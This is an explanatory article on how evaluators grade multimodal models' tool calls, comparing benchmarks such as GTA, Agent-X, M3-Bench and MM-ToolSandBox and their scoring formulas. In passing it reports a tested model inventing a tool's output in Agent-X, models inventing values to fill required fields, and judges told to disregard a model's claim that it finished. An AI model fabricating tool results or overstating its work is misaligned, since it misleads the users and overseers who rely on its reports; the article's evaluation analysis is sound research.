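# How evaluators judge a multimodal model's tool calls: need, choice of tool and correctness of arguments

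## What a grader of tool calls has to decide

A multimodal model is an AI model that accepts images as well as text. Developers often connect it to tools, which are outside functions that it can call while working on an answer to crop a picture, run code or search the web. Evaluators can judge the final answer alone, but many now also examine the calls. They do so because each call costs money and takes time, a needless call can spoil an answer the model would otherwise have got right, and a model can reach the right answer by luck despite making bad calls.

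A grader of tool calls has to decide whether the model needed a tool at that point, whether it chose the right one, and whether the arguments (the values it passed to the tool) were correct. Graders may be people or other AI models, and they do not all define "need" or "correct" the same way.

### How a model calls a tool

According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a developer first supplies a schema for each tool that lists its arguments, their types and which ones are required. To use a tool, the model emits a structured request instead of ordinary prose. Software outside the model runs the operation and returns the result to the conversation. The model then either makes another call or writes its answer. It receives the schema and the result, but never the tool's code.

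In the format described in Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, a request contains the tool's name, the arguments, and an identifier that later matches the result to the request. The result may be text, such as a page of search results, or a new image, such as an enlarged corner of a photograph. The model can then process the new image in the same way as the user's images.

A model given several pictures needs a way to specify which one a tool should act on. *AGENTVISTA* (Su, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 209 difficult tasks built on real photographs and screenshots, numbers the user's pictures `original_image_1`, `original_image_2` and so on, and uses a second series of numbers for pictures that the model's own code has produced. Its web search tool requires a query and accepts an optional maximum number of results. The benchmark allows up to 30 turns of tool use per task, and OpenAI's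 GPT-5 took 12.67 on average. The grader works from the trajectory, which is the full record of reasoning, calls, results and final answer.

### A constructed example

The following example is invented and recurs in later sections. A user sends three photos: (1) a shop front with a small sign, (2) a legible price list and (3) a receipt. The user asks what a coffee costs and whether the shop opens on Sunday. The model makes four tool calls.

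| Call | Tool and arguments | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Zoom on image 2 | An enlarged price list |
| 2 | Zoom on image 3, while looking for the sign | An enlarged receipt, with no sign in it |
| 3 | Zoom on image 1 | An enlarged sign, from which the model reads the shop's name |
| 4 | Web search for "coffee shop Sunday opening hours" | The right shop's hours, because the search tool uses the user's location |

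The final answer is right on both points. The reference trajectory, a sequence of calls that people wrote as the standard for comparison, has only two steps, a zoom on image 1 and then a search with the shop's name and town. In a tool-free run, where the same model answers the same question without tools, it gets the price right and the opening hours wrong.

### Three questions, and two that graders mix in

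Call 1 may have been unnecessary, since the price list was already legible. All the calls use a suitable tool, since zooming helps with reading a small sign and searching helps with finding opening hours. Searching the web for a price printed in photo 2 would have been a poor choice. Calls 2 and 4 have incorrect arguments. Call 2 specifies the wrong photo, and call 4 leaves out the one piece of information that would identify the shop.

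Graders often also consider whether the tool ran, but a good call can fail because a server is down, and a bad call can return without an error. Anthropic's error flag for tool results does not show whether the model was at fault. One of the company's examples uses the flag when a weather service is offline, which is not the model's fault, and another uses it when the model makes the mistake of leaving out a required location.

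In practice, it is hard to separate tool failures from wrong arguments. Su and colleagues describe a task in which the model had to reassemble a jigsaw puzzle from a photograph. It wrote code to separate the pieces, but the code found only 24 of the expected 35. They classify this as a "tool execution failure", although the code interpreter ran the code and returned a picture of the pieces. Because the code was the argument of the call, a grader who judged the tool and the argument separately would record that the tool ran but the argument was wrong.

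Graders also lower a call's grade when the model uses its result badly. In the coffee-shop example, call 3 returns the shop's name, but the model leaves it out of its next search. That mistake is in call 4, so it isn't a reason to mark call 3 down.

### What images add

When a user types "book two seats to Paris", a grader can check the arguments of the booking call against the typed words. When the request includes a photograph, the text may not give the values. The model then has to get them from the image, and the grader has to check them against it.

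When the user has sent three pictures, 3 is a valid image index, but it is the wrong one for a sign that appears in picture 1. Similarly, a crop box can lie inside the picture and miss the evidence, or take in so much of the scene that the detail stays too small to read. Even a well-placed crop may not be enough. In one case that Su and colleagues report, the model had to identify authors from photographs in a bookshop window. It cut the display into smaller regions, but the faces remained ambiguous, and it settled on Anthony Doerr when the right answer was Donna Tartt.

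When a model bases a search query on a visual mistake, the mistake can affect the rest of the trajectory. Another of their tasks shows a university basketball arena. The model misread an unclear logo on the floor, settled on the wrong university, and took generic features such as the roof trusses as confirmation. A query based on such a misreading can be well phrased and return accurate results, but they will be about the wrong place. Su and colleagues had a model label the failures of four leading systems, and visual misidentification was the most frequent label for each.

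### Fitting the schema and being true to the image

Software can guarantee that an argument fits its schema. A model produces text one token (a word or fragment of a word) at a time, and the software blocks every token that the schema would not allow next. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* calls this method grammar-constrained sampling. If the schema requires a whole number of passengers, the model can write 2 but not "two". The method also ensures that the model calls a tool that exists.

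OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) reported that a new model with this constraint matched complex schemas in 100% of the company's tests, against less than 40% for an older model without it. Training alone had brought the new model to 93%. The announcement also warned that the model "may still make mistakes within the values". The company's current guide, *Structured Outputs*, repeats this warning and adds that a model may invent values when the input has nothing to do with the fields, because it always tries to fill in the schema. This matters to a grader of image tools because a model that cannot read a shop's sign may likewise invent a name if the schema requires one.

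*MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a simulated set of phone and computer apps for testing such models, gives a clear example. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus had to copy a part number from a dense screenshot into a note. It checked the project folder, looked up how the note tool worked and created the note, but it wrote `xc7z0p-ffvd970-1-e` where the screenshot showed `xcku3p-ffva676-1-e`. The tool accepts any text as a note, so it reported success.

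This error is common. Among the four strong models whose failures Ma and colleagues sorted by cause, between 49% and 53% of failures came from wrong information in an otherwise correct workflow. Checks on format and successful execution are easy to run, and developers should run them, but they miss many of the errors models now make. Only a comparison with the picture, or with a trusted record of what it shows, can catch a false value in a valid field.

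### Need judged in advance and need judged afterwards

A grader can judge need in advance, by asking whether a call was reasonable given what the model knew before making it. *ToolTurns* (2026), a benchmark of conversations with tool use, takes this approach by instructing its model judge to assess relevance from the call and its arguments and to disregard the response. A search that found nothing still counts as necessary "if it should or could have produced a useful result".

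A grader can also ask whether the call in fact changed what the model could answer. This is need judged afterwards, and it calls for a comparison. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, ran language models on the same questions with the tool forbidden and with the tool compulsory. For a question *x*, they define the tool's utility as the difference between the two scores:

utility(*x*) = score with tool(*x*) − score without tool(*x*)

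They separate need from whether the tool helps. A model needs help when its score without the tool falls below an acceptable level, even if the tool then fails to improve the answer. In one experiment GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, described 500 people, places and things with and without web search. It needed help on 350 of them, and searching improved 44% of those answers. It did well unaided on the other 150, and searching made 32% of those answers worse.

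Judging a tool call in hindsight can be unfair to the model. On the same task, GPT-5.5 scored 0.85 without search and 0.86 when it had to search every time. A policy that searched only where searching helped would have scored 0.94. Wu and colleagues call that policy an upper bound because it requires seeing the outcomes with and without search, which no model can do before it calls. Hindsight is therefore useful for measuring how much a tool helps, but it is a poor way to decide whether a particular choice was sensible.

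*Toolcompass* (2026) falls between the two. Its grader, also a model, sees the history, the call and the immediate result, but not the later steps or the final outcome. It labels each call as direct use, useful trialing or unproductive trialing. A call that returns an error can count as useful if the error message reveals something new about how the tool works, so a failed attempt can earn credit that it would rarely get from a test based on the final answer.

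In the coffee-shop example, the two standards lead to opposite judgments. Zooming in on the shop front was the best of the four calls when judged in advance, and searching without the shop's name was careless. Judged afterwards, the zoom contributed nothing because the model left the name out of its search, while the careless search supplied the opening hours that the model had got wrong without tools. The tool-free run can't show which calls mattered, because it removes all four at once, so a grader has to work that out from the trajectory.

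Need also depends on which model is answering. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, object to giving each question the same label for every model. They ran each model ten times per question without tools and counted a tool as necessary if the model failed even once. By that standard, four small models either called a tool they didn't need or failed to call one they did need on 26.5% to 54.0% of arithmetic questions. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) instead builds need into the task, using 18 test environments whose difficulty levels are meant to separate tasks that require a tool from tasks that do not.

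Fixed labels take less work, and everyone can apply the same ones, but they go out of date as models improve. Su and colleagues removed every task that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro could solve without tools. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, then answered 18.18% of the remaining tasks correctly without tools. Some of those answers may have been lucky guesses, but probably not every task in the set requires a tool for every model.

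### What the grader compares with, and who the grader is

A reference trajectory gives the grader a fixed standard for judging a response. In the coffee-shop example, it reveals two extra calls and a query without a name. But a task may have several good solutions. Ma and colleagues measured how many of the tools on a reference path each model had called, and cautioned that this figure shows agreement with one path and does not directly measure success. Their model judge must not require a particular tool or sequence unless the task requires it.

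Without a reference, the grader relies on either a rubric (a written list of criteria) or the final answer alone. Su and colleagues had annotators record the tool steps behind every answer, and a separate group retraced those steps to verify the task. But a model's score depends only on its final answer, so the coffee-shop response would lose no points for its stray zoom or its vague search.

Human annotators are slow, particularly with images. An expert takes about 30 minutes to solve one *AGENTVISTA* task. A model judge can grade thousands of trajectories, but to check a crop or a query against the photograph, it must read the same details, such as a small sign, that the first model may have misread. Researchers therefore test model judges against people, often with Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for agreement expected by chance. Ma and colleagues gave their annotators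 exactly the information that the model judge received, so that any disagreement would reflect a difference in judgement. They also told the judge to trust the tools' results and the state of the database, and to ignore the tested model's claim that it had finished the job.

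## Comparison with a reference sequence of calls: GTA, Agent-X and M3-Bench

The benchmarks GTA, Agent-X and M3-Bench grade a model's tool calls on tasks with images by comparing them with a reference sequence of calls. They differ in how closely a model has to follow the reference, but all three can lower a model's score for solving the task another way.

### GTA: predicting the next step

*GTA* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) is an early benchmark of this kind. People wrote its 229 tasks, and each comes with one or two real images, such as a photograph, a table or a page of handwriting. A model can use 14 tools, including text recognition, object counting, a calculator and web search. The tasks don't name the tools. In one task, the user asks how much to pay for the soda in a picture, based on the menu, and the model has to work out that it should count the sodas and read the prices.

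Three annotators with computer science training solved the tasks using the real tools. For every step, they recorded the tool's name, its argument values and its output. They discarded a task if a tool misread an image, so the reference trajectories don't show how to recover when a tool fails.

The detailed scores come from a step-by-step mode. The model sees the question and the first *n* steps of the reference, and has to predict step *n* + 1. No tool runs. An early mistake therefore cannot spoil the later steps, and evaluators can see where a model goes wrong. Wang and colleagues report four scores in this mode:

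- instruction accuracy, the share of steps that the model completes without an error
- tool accuracy, which measures whether it selects the reference's tool
- argument accuracy, which measures whether it predicts the arguments correctly
- summary accuracy, which measures how well it writes the final answer after seeing all the reference steps

In a second, end-to-end mode, the model runs the tools itself. Evaluators compare its final answer and the set of tools it used with the reference. The table gives results in percent for four of the 16 models.

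| Model | Instruction | Tool | Argument | Summary | Final answer (end-to-end) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 85.19 | 61.40 | 37.88 | 75.00 | 46.59 |
| GPT-4o | 86.42 | 70.38 | 35.19 | 72.77 | 41.52 |
| Llama 3 70B | 47.60 | 36.80 | 4.31 | 69.06 | 8.32 |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 42.25 | 18.85 | 6.28 | 60.06 | 12.42 |

In GTA, argument accuracy was the lowest of the four scores for every model, and it correlated most strongly with final-answer accuracy. Llama 3 70B chose the right tool about twice as often as Qwen1.5 14B, but it did worse on arguments and gave fewer correct answers. GPT-4o and GPT-4 show the same pattern. A correlation across 16 models doesn't prove that bad arguments caused the wrong answers, but it is plausible that a chain of calls would fail at the part models do worst.

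Argument accuracy is less clearly defined. Wang and colleagues define it as accuracy in predicting argument names, but in their discussion they say it also covers values and format. The low scores suggest that values did count, because the schema already gives the model the names. Format mattered too, since 83% of Claude 3 Opus's calling errors were badly formatted arguments. Constrained sampling now prevents most formatting errors, so the 2024 figures are a poor guide to how often current models get arguments wrong.

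*GTA-2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) kept the short tasks and added long, open-ended ones. According to a summary of the paper, leading models in April 2026 still solved fewer than half of the short tasks, and the best result on the long ones was 14.39%.

Other researchers still use the original tasks, but not always the original scores. On the 229 tasks, *ReGRPO* (2026), a method for training tool-using models, reports a "ToolAcc" that measures whether calls are valid, whereas the original benchmark's ToolAcc measures whether the model chose the right tool. The two figures are therefore not comparable.

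### Agent-X: a judge that compares each step

*Agent-X* (Ashraf, Saqib and colleagues, 2025) has a larger set of 828 tasks, 716 with images and 112 with videos. GPT-4o drafted the questions and reference trajectories, and human annotators corrected them. A model judge grades the tested model's steps.

Tool precision measures the choice of tool. The judge receives the question, the reference steps and the model's steps. It gives a score of 1 to each step whose tool matches the reference tool and suits the task at hand, and 0 otherwise. Extra steps and omitted reference steps also score 0. The final score is the average.

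Suppose the reference has four steps. A model that reproduces all four and then adds one call to check its result scores 4/5, or 0.80, while a model that leaves out one of the four scores 3/4, or 0.75. The extra check therefore lowers the score almost as much as skipping a required step.

The rule is not always reasonable, because some reference steps are unnecessary. In one task, a model is given an image of a kitchen and must identify the type of room and read a poster in it. The reference steps are to describe the scene, locate the poster and read its text. But the text tool returns all the visible text in the image with its position, so a model could skip locating the poster.

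If the judge matches steps by purpose, that model scores 1, 0 and 1, averaging 0.67. Matching them by position lowers the average to 0.33, because the text tool appears where the reference has the locating tool. The instructions don't specify which method to use, but they do require annotators to include at least three steps and two tools in every reference, which encourages padding.

A reference can also be wrong. In another task, the model must find the highest point on a plotted surface. The formula, shown in an image of the code, is z = sin(x²) + cos(y²), which has a maximum of 2 within the plotted range. The reference answer is 0.24, and one of the reference steps contains a misreading of the formula. A model would have to depart from the reference to solve this task correctly.

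Ashraf and colleagues also report tool accuracy, which does not use the reference sequence. For each step, the judge receives the task, the tool, its input and output, and the tool's specification. It gives 1 if the output is valid and clearly relevant, 0.5 if it is partly so, and 0 if it is badly formatted, irrelevant or unhelpful. An extra step does not lower the score if its output is useful. The judge is not separately instructed to check the arguments, so a wrong argument lowers the score only if it visibly harms the output.

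Tool accuracy could also give credit for an invented result if the judge fails to notice it. The paper says that its software executes the tools, but the prompt shown for the tested models instructs them to write each tool's output. In one published failure, the model wrote that a plotting tool had returned a sentence about which line on a chart rose fastest, although the tool can only return a picture.

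The two scores rank the strongest models very differently. The table shows the four models with the most correct final answers, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| Model | Tool precision | Tool accuracy | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o4-mini | 0.32 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.36 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4o | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.37 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.36 |

Of these four, o4-mini followed the reference sequence least closely but gave the best answers. Weaker models tended to do badly on both measures, so tool precision is somewhat informative. Among the strongest models, though, it may penalise solving tasks in ways that differ from the reference.

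GPT-4o's lead in tool precision also depends on the judge. As judge, GPT-4o gave itself 0.47, the highest score of any model. Qwen-14B, an open model, gave it 0.27, well behind Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.40. People who graded five models on 50 tasks gave GPT-4o the lowest score, 0.39, and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest, 0.66. For tool precision, these figures contradict Ashraf and colleagues' conclusion that rankings are consistent across judges. One possible reason the judges disagree is that GPT-4o drafted the reference trajectories, which may still reflect how it uses tools, even after human editing. Ashraf and colleagues report Cohen's kappa between judges for five of their measures, including 0.83 for tool accuracy, but not for tool precision.

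A third score compares the set of tools the model used with the set in the reference, ignoring order and repetition. A model that crops an image four times where the reference crops it once loses no points, even if three of the crops were unnecessary.

### M³-Bench: pairing calls by similarity

In *M³-Bench*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2025) use a formula instead of a model judge to compare calls. They argue that model judges favour models trained like themselves, reward long explanations and rarely check arguments. Their benchmark tests calls over the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to tools through servers. The benchmark covers 28 kinds of task and 232 tools on 27 servers. Its 211 reference trajectories contain 1,337 calls, or about six each.

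A reference starts as one model's solution to the task. A second model removes failed and unnecessary calls and groups those that could run at the same time, and people then check the result. Zhou and colleagues showed 30 researchers pairs of trajectories, and the researchers preferred the edited version to the original in 589 of 600 comparisons. This is good evidence that the editing helps, but the researchers did not compare the reference with other good solutions.

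The software pairs the model's calls with the reference calls as follows:

1. It writes each call as a line of text containing the tool's name and arguments.
2. A sentence encoder, a small language model, turns each line into a vector (a list of numbers). Texts with similar meanings should get vectors that point in similar directions.
3. For each reference call *i* and model call *j* to the same tool, the software computes the cosine similarity of their vectors, S(*i*, *j*) = (x*ᵢ* · x*ⱼ*) / (|x*ᵢ*| |x*ⱼ*|). The value is 1 when the vectors point the same way. Calls to different tools can never form a pair.
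4. Each pair has a cost of 1 − S. If S is below 0.6, the software rules the pair out.
5. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assigning items one to one, finds the set of pairs with the lowest total cost.

One-to-one pairing prevents a single good call from earning credit for several reference calls. The algorithm chooses all the pairs together because choosing the best pair first can leave poor matches for the remaining calls. With ten calls on each side, there are more than 3.6 million complete pairings, and the algorithm finds the best one without checking them all.

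Here is an invented example. A user photographs two bottles and asks for a spreadsheet of their online prices. The reference has three calls: a product search for "Pepsi 20 oz bottle", another for "Coca-Cola 20 oz bottle", and a call that writes the spreadsheet. The model makes three product searches and never writes the spreadsheet. The similarities between the searches are:

| Reference search | Model: "cola 20 oz bottle" | Model: "Pepsi soda" | Model: "potato crisps" |
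|---|---|---|---|
| "Pepsi 20 oz bottle" | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.45 |
| "Coca-Cola 20 oz bottle" | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.43 |

The highest number is 0.86, but taking that pair first would leave Coca-Cola with "Pepsi soda", and the two pairs' distances from 1 would total 0.14 + 0.38 = 0.52. The algorithm instead pairs Pepsi with "Pepsi soda" and Coca-Cola with "cola 20 oz bottle", which lowers the total to 0.16 + 0.17 = 0.33. The search for crisps and the missing spreadsheet call remain unpaired.

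Three scores follow from the pairs:

- recall = pairs / reference calls = 2/3
- precision = pairs / calls the model made = 2/3
- argument similarity = average similarity of the pairs that reach 0.8 = (0.84 + 0.83) / 2 = 0.835

The 0.8 threshold means that a worse query can raise argument similarity. If the second pair's similarity were 0.70 instead of 0.83, the pair would still count towards recall and precision but would drop out of the average, and argument similarity would rise to 0.84. Zhou and colleagues chose both thresholds by comparing them with people's judgements of 40 pairs of calls, a small sample for 232 tools.

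M3-Bench scores the structure of the workflow separately. Step coherence falls when the model spreads calls from one reference step over several steps. In one task, the model has to cut out every animal in a picture. The reference detects the animals in one step and makes four crops together in the next. A model that made the same four crops one after another would have perfect recall, precision and argument similarity, but its step coherence would be (1 × 1 + 4 × ¼) / 5 = 0.4. Merge purity falls when the model combines calls from different reference steps into one step, and order consistency falls when it reverses the order of steps.

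Scoring step coherence separately from argument correctness helps a developer decide what to fix. Low step coherence means that a model is losing time by making calls one after another when it could have made them together, and this needs a different remedy from a wrong argument.

### What the M³-Bench results measure

GPT-5 had the highest average score of the 14 models, 0.482, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro with 0.423 and Grok 4 with 0.411. The last column of this table, argument similarity divided by recall, is not in the paper.

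| Model | Calls per task | Recall | Precision | Argument similarity | Divided by recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 14.77 | 0.627 | 0.264 | 0.583 | 0.93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.95 | 0.501 | 0.449 | 0.433 | 0.86 |
| Grok 4 | 7.64 | 0.465 | 0.387 | 0.408 | 0.88 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 2.73 | 0.193 | 0.480 | 0.166 | 0.86 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that models have persistent problems with argument fidelity in particular. The published figures don't clearly support this. Argument similarity is an average of values of at least 0.8, so any model with a qualifying pair should score at least 0.8, but even GPT-5 scores only 0.583.

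The published argument similarity scores are probably low because they were multiplied by recall. The paper describes this weighting for the three structure scores, where it stops a model with very few matches from scoring well, but does not mention it for argument similarity. However, dividing argument similarity by recall gives a value between 0.84 and 0.96 for all 14 models, as this explanation predicts. If it is right, the low scores mainly reflect reference calls that had no match, and the calls that did match closely had arguments similar in wording to the reference.

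Arguments may still have been a serious problem, because a call with a badly wrong argument may fall below the 0.6 threshold, go unmatched and count as missing. Recall therefore mixes calls the model never made with calls it made badly, and a developer would have to read the trajectories to tell them apart.

Precision is also hard to interpret because it penalizes every unmatched call equally. GPT-5 made more than twice as many calls as the references contain. About four of its calls per task matched a reference call, and about eleven did not. Some of the eleven were probably wasted, but others may have been retries after a failed call, checks on a doubtful result, or steps on a different route to the answer. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the highest precision of any model mainly because it made so few calls.

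### When several sequences are valid

The main objection to all such comparisons is that they "arbitrarily privilege one valid path", as *TIER* (2026), which presents a method for training models to combine tools, puts it. A model can often do independent steps in either order, or get the same information from a different tool.

Similarity matching partly answers this objection. It ignores the order of calls within a step and can give credit for a search query worded differently from the reference. It also pairs calls regardless of which step they came from, so a model that later corrects a mistake gets credit for the correction. In GTA's step-by-step mode, the model cannot correct itself this way because it must predict the next reference step, even if it would have taken another route from the start.

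But a model that uses a different tool gets no credit. If the reference sequence uses a geocoding tool to find a place and the model uses a map search, the reference call counts as missing and the model's call as unnecessary. Zhou and colleagues chose tools with little overlap, which makes this less common. It would happen often on an ordinary computer, where a model can read a table with a text recognition tool, with code it writes or directly from the image.

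The structure scores can also penalise good work. One M³-Bench task asks the model to plan a fishing trip from a photo of a fish. The first step of the reference looks up the species and a fishing spot. The next three steps check the weather, plot a route and search for restaurants, one after another, although none of them depends on the others. Suppose a model makes the same five calls but runs the last three together, which is faster. Merge purity is

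1 − H / ln *G*

where *G* is the number of reference steps with a match, here 4, and H measures how far the model's steps mix calls from different reference steps. The model's first step is unmixed and adds nothing. Its second step holds three of the five calls, each from a different reference step, and adds (3/5) × ln 3 = 0.66. The score is 1 − 0.66/1.39, or about 0.52, for a plan that is better than the reference. Order consistency has a similar flaw, because it counts every reversal between steps, whether or not one step depends on the other.

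Extra checks are also hard to judge against a reference trajectory. Whether a second look at an image is sensible depends on how doubtful the first result was, and the trajectory seldom shows this. In GTA, annotators discarded tasks in which a tool misread the image. In M³-Bench, the second model deletes failed and unnecessary calls after seeing how everything turned out. The references are therefore made with hindsight, whereas the tested model has to decide whether to trust a tool's result before it knows the outcome.

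In contrast, the judge in *CanvasAgent* (2026), a system that creates and edits images with tools, accepts calls in any order and rewards verification. It must give 0 to any trajectory with a single call, even if the resulting picture is good, because the model did not check its work. In Agent-X, a final check would lower the model's tool precision. Neither rule depends on whether there was anything to check. M³-Bench treats extra calls inconsistently. It warns the tested models that extra calls may reduce their score, and precision does fall, but it tells the judges of one of its other scores not to penalise extra steps.

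Evaluators have loosened the comparison in several ways. *TIER* drops the reference trajectory and rewards valid format, agreement with the schema, successful execution and a correct final answer, so any sequence of calls that works earns full marks. However, it does not check arguments against the image, so a false value in a valid field passes unless it makes the final answer wrong.

*EnvFactory* (2026), which trains models in simulated tool environments, keeps the reference but gives it only part of the weight:

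R = α · R(trajectory) + (1 − α) · R(state) − γ · P(length)

The first term measures how closely the model's calls match the reference calls, the second compares the final contents of the database with the correct contents, and the third subtracts a penalty for long sequences. The weights α and γ set the balance between the terms. A model that uses a different sequence of calls can still score on the second term, but a sensible checking call doesn't change the database and may add to the length penalty. Some other benchmarks, such as *MM-ToolSandBox*, avoid fixed sequences, while others use human solutions only to judge how many calls a task should take.

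In *Choosing Before Acting* (2026), the judge sees the reference with a note that it is "not ... the only valid solution". It gives a score from 0 to 10 and says whether the choice of tools, their order and the use of their results were reasonable. This is probably the fairest way to use a reference when different sequences of calls can solve a task, but it relies on the judge to recognise a good alternative. The judge's form also has no separate entry for arguments.

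If the reference is sound, a close match is good evidence that a model chose suitable tools. A poor match is much weaker evidence that it chose unsuitable ones, so evaluators should look at the trajectory before counting it as a failure.

### Why text similarity is a poor test of an image index

Similarity matching works best on arguments made of words. "Pepsi 20 oz bottle" and "20-ounce Pepsi" mean the same thing, and a sentence encoder can give them similar vectors. But similarity matching can miss a wrong image index. "Zoom on image 1" and "zoom on image 2" differ by one character, so their vectors are likely to be close, even though one call may enlarge the shop sign and the other the price list.

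*Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 widely used sentence encoders, which turn text into vectors, on invented financial statements. The encoders generally struggled to capture numerical details, such as the difference between growth of 2% and growth of 20%. An image index should be even harder to capture, because it is an arbitrary label and the surrounding text may give no clue to which image is right.

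Crop boxes have the same problem. In the M³-Bench task with the animals, the reference crops the elephant from a box whose horizontal coordinates run from 473 to 1079, and the horse from one that runs from 1105 to 1428, so the boxes do not overlap. As text, however, the two calls have the same tool, input image and field names. They differ only in their coordinates and in the name of the output file, "elephant" or "horse", and the model could have chosen any name. A crop of the wrong part of the picture could therefore pass as a close match.

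Exact comparison has the opposite problem. If a model moved the elephant's box five pixels right and five pixels down, all four coordinates would differ from the reference. But the two boxes would share 97% of the total area they cover, and the model would see almost the same elephant.

The problem also affects tests for repeated calls. *LAMMI-Pathology* (2026), a tool-using system for medical images, counts two calls to the same tool as redundant if their inputs have a Jaccard similarity above 0.7. Applied to words, this is the number of different words the inputs share divided by the number of different words in the two combined. The inputs "zoom into image 1 to read the shop sign" and "zoom into image 2 to read the shop sign" share eight of ten words, for a similarity of 0.8, so the second call would count as a repeat even though it is for a different photo.

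A better comparison would grade each argument according to its type. The grader would require the right image index, measure how far two crop boxes overlap, and use text similarity only for queries and other free text. Some arguments need not match at all. *EnvFactory* gives the example of a limit on the number of results, which can vary between equally good calls. The grader would also need to accept more than one image index when two photos show the same sign, because zooming in on either is correct.

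## Checking arguments by their effects: MM-ToolSandBox

In MM-ToolSandBox, Apple's benchmark of simulated apps, Ma and colleagues check the apps' records after the model has finished, rather than the arguments of its calls. They compare the values in those records according to their type. If a model misreads a receipt and enters the wrong amount, that amount will be in the database, whichever calls the model used. Any sequence of calls that produces the right records gets full credit. This method can't detect a mistake that leaves no record, such as zooming in on the wrong photo.

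### How a scenario runs

The benchmark has 258 scenarios and 511 tools in 16 kinds of app, including email, shopping, notes and shared expenses. It extends *ToolSandbox*, an earlier Apple environment with 34 tools and no images. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 plays the user, following a script of two to five rounds and sending three to six images in all. It cannot see the images and is told not to reveal what is in them, so the tested model has to read them itself. In some scenarios the user changes the goal halfway. In some, the user gives a wrong detail about an image and corrects it later, which tests whether the model notices the mismatch.

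The environment stores each image under a fixed identifier that tools and messages use to refer to it, so a model can still crop a first-round photo in the fourth round. The identifiers in the trajectory also show which image each call acted on, but neither of the benchmark's two scoring mechanisms has a separate entry for a call that refers to the wrong image.

Ma and colleagues give the model tools for cropping, rotating and enhancing images, and let it decide when to use them. But the model's instructions may discourage it from taking a closer look. They forbid it to fetch an attached image again, and when text is small, they tell it to "extract what you can and proceed" without asking for a clearer picture. These instructions may partly explain some of the misreadings in the results.

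### Why images that arrive together are harder

Success rates are about 20 percentage points lower when all the images arrive in the first message than when they arrive over several rounds. Ma and colleagues attribute the gap to weak memory for multiple images. Images sent over several rounds usually arrive with the requests that concern them, but when all the images are sent at the start, a later request often refers to one from dozens of tool calls earlier.

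Suppose a user sends a menu, a poster and a receipt, asks the model to do two other tasks, and then asks it to enter the total as an expense. The model has to work out that the total is on the receipt, identify the right image and read the number from it. If the user had sent the receipt with the last request, the model would hardly have had to choose an image.

This explanation is plausible, but the 20-point gap comes from comparing different scenarios. The software that generated them chose an arrival pattern to suit each group of images, so the scenarios may differ in other ways. For example, images may be more likely to arrive together in tasks that combine several of them, and such tasks were nearly twice as difficult for Claude 4.5 Opus as looking things up one image at a time. A firmer test would run each scenario twice, changing only the timing of the images.

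### Entity F1: comparing the records

The first scoring mechanism, Entity F1, measures how close the final database is to the expected one. An entity is a single record, such as a contact or an expense. The software calculates the score as follows:

1. It compares the database before and after the task, and lists every record that the model created, changed or deleted.
2. It pairs these records with the expected ones, using the same Hungarian algorithm as M³-Bench.
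3. It scores each field in a pair from 0 to 1. Identifiers and numbers must match exactly, and times have their own check. For free text it uses ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed.
4. It averages the field scores to get a score for the record.
5. It calculates precision and recall as in M³-Bench, but for records instead of calls, and combines them: Entity F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).
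6. If the model changed any table that the task did not involve, it sets the score to zero.

Suppose a user sends a photo of a restaurant receipt and asks the model to enter the bill as a shared expense and set a reminder to pay it. The total is 48.60, but the model reads it as 43.60.

| Record | Field | Expected | Model's entry | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expense | Description | Dinner at Rosa's | Dinner at Rosa's | 1 |
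| Expense | Amount | 48.60 | 43.60 | 0 |
| Expense | Payer's ID | 17 | 17 | 1 |
| Expense | Date | 6 March | 6 March | 1 |
| Reminder | Title | Pay Dana | Pay Dana | 1 |
| Reminder | Time | 9 March, 10:00 | 9 March, 10:00 | 1 |

The expense scores 0.75 and the reminder scores 1. If these partial scores count towards precision and recall, as the metric's description implies, then precision, recall and Entity F1 are all (0.75 + 1) / 2 = 0.875.

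That is a high score for a response that got the most important number wrong. If the model had read the amount correctly but set the reminder twice, precision would be 2/3, recall 1 and Entity F1 0.80. If it had done everything correctly but also saved a note that nobody asked for, Entity F1 would be zero. The user would probably mind the wrong amount more than a duplicate reminder or an extra note.

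Text overlap can also score a wrong answer higher than a correct one. If the expected message is "Dinner is on Friday at 7", then "Dinner is on Friday at 9" shares five of six words and scores 0.83, while the correct "On Friday we eat at 7" shares only four words in order and scores 0.67. This can affect many of the values that a model copies from an image, because they end up in free text. The part number that Claude 4.5 Opus copied wrongly went into a note, where the other words could still raise the score even though six of the number's 18 characters were wrong.

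Entity F1 also depends on the expected database being correct. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the scenarios, including the records before and after each task. Claude 4.5 Opus then attempted each scenario, with instructions that listed the expected changes, the success criteria and the tools. Three experts reviewed the results for 300 scenarios, corrected about 50 and removed 42. These checks make the expected records more trustworthy, but they may favour Claude models, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge, because the remaining scenarios are ones a Claude model could complete.

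### The judge's five criteria

The second mechanism is a model judge, Claude 4.5 Sonnet. It receives the success criteria for the task, the conversation, the calls and their results, the changes to the database, and the images. It then gives a pass or a fail on five criteria:

- **task completion**: the model performed the main action, and the tool call succeeded
- **instruction following**: every required detail is present and correct
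- **tool use validity**: the model used tools in a valid way, and sufficiently for the task
- **no side effects**: the model did nothing beyond what the task needed
- **information accuracy**: the information agrees with the tool results, the database and the images

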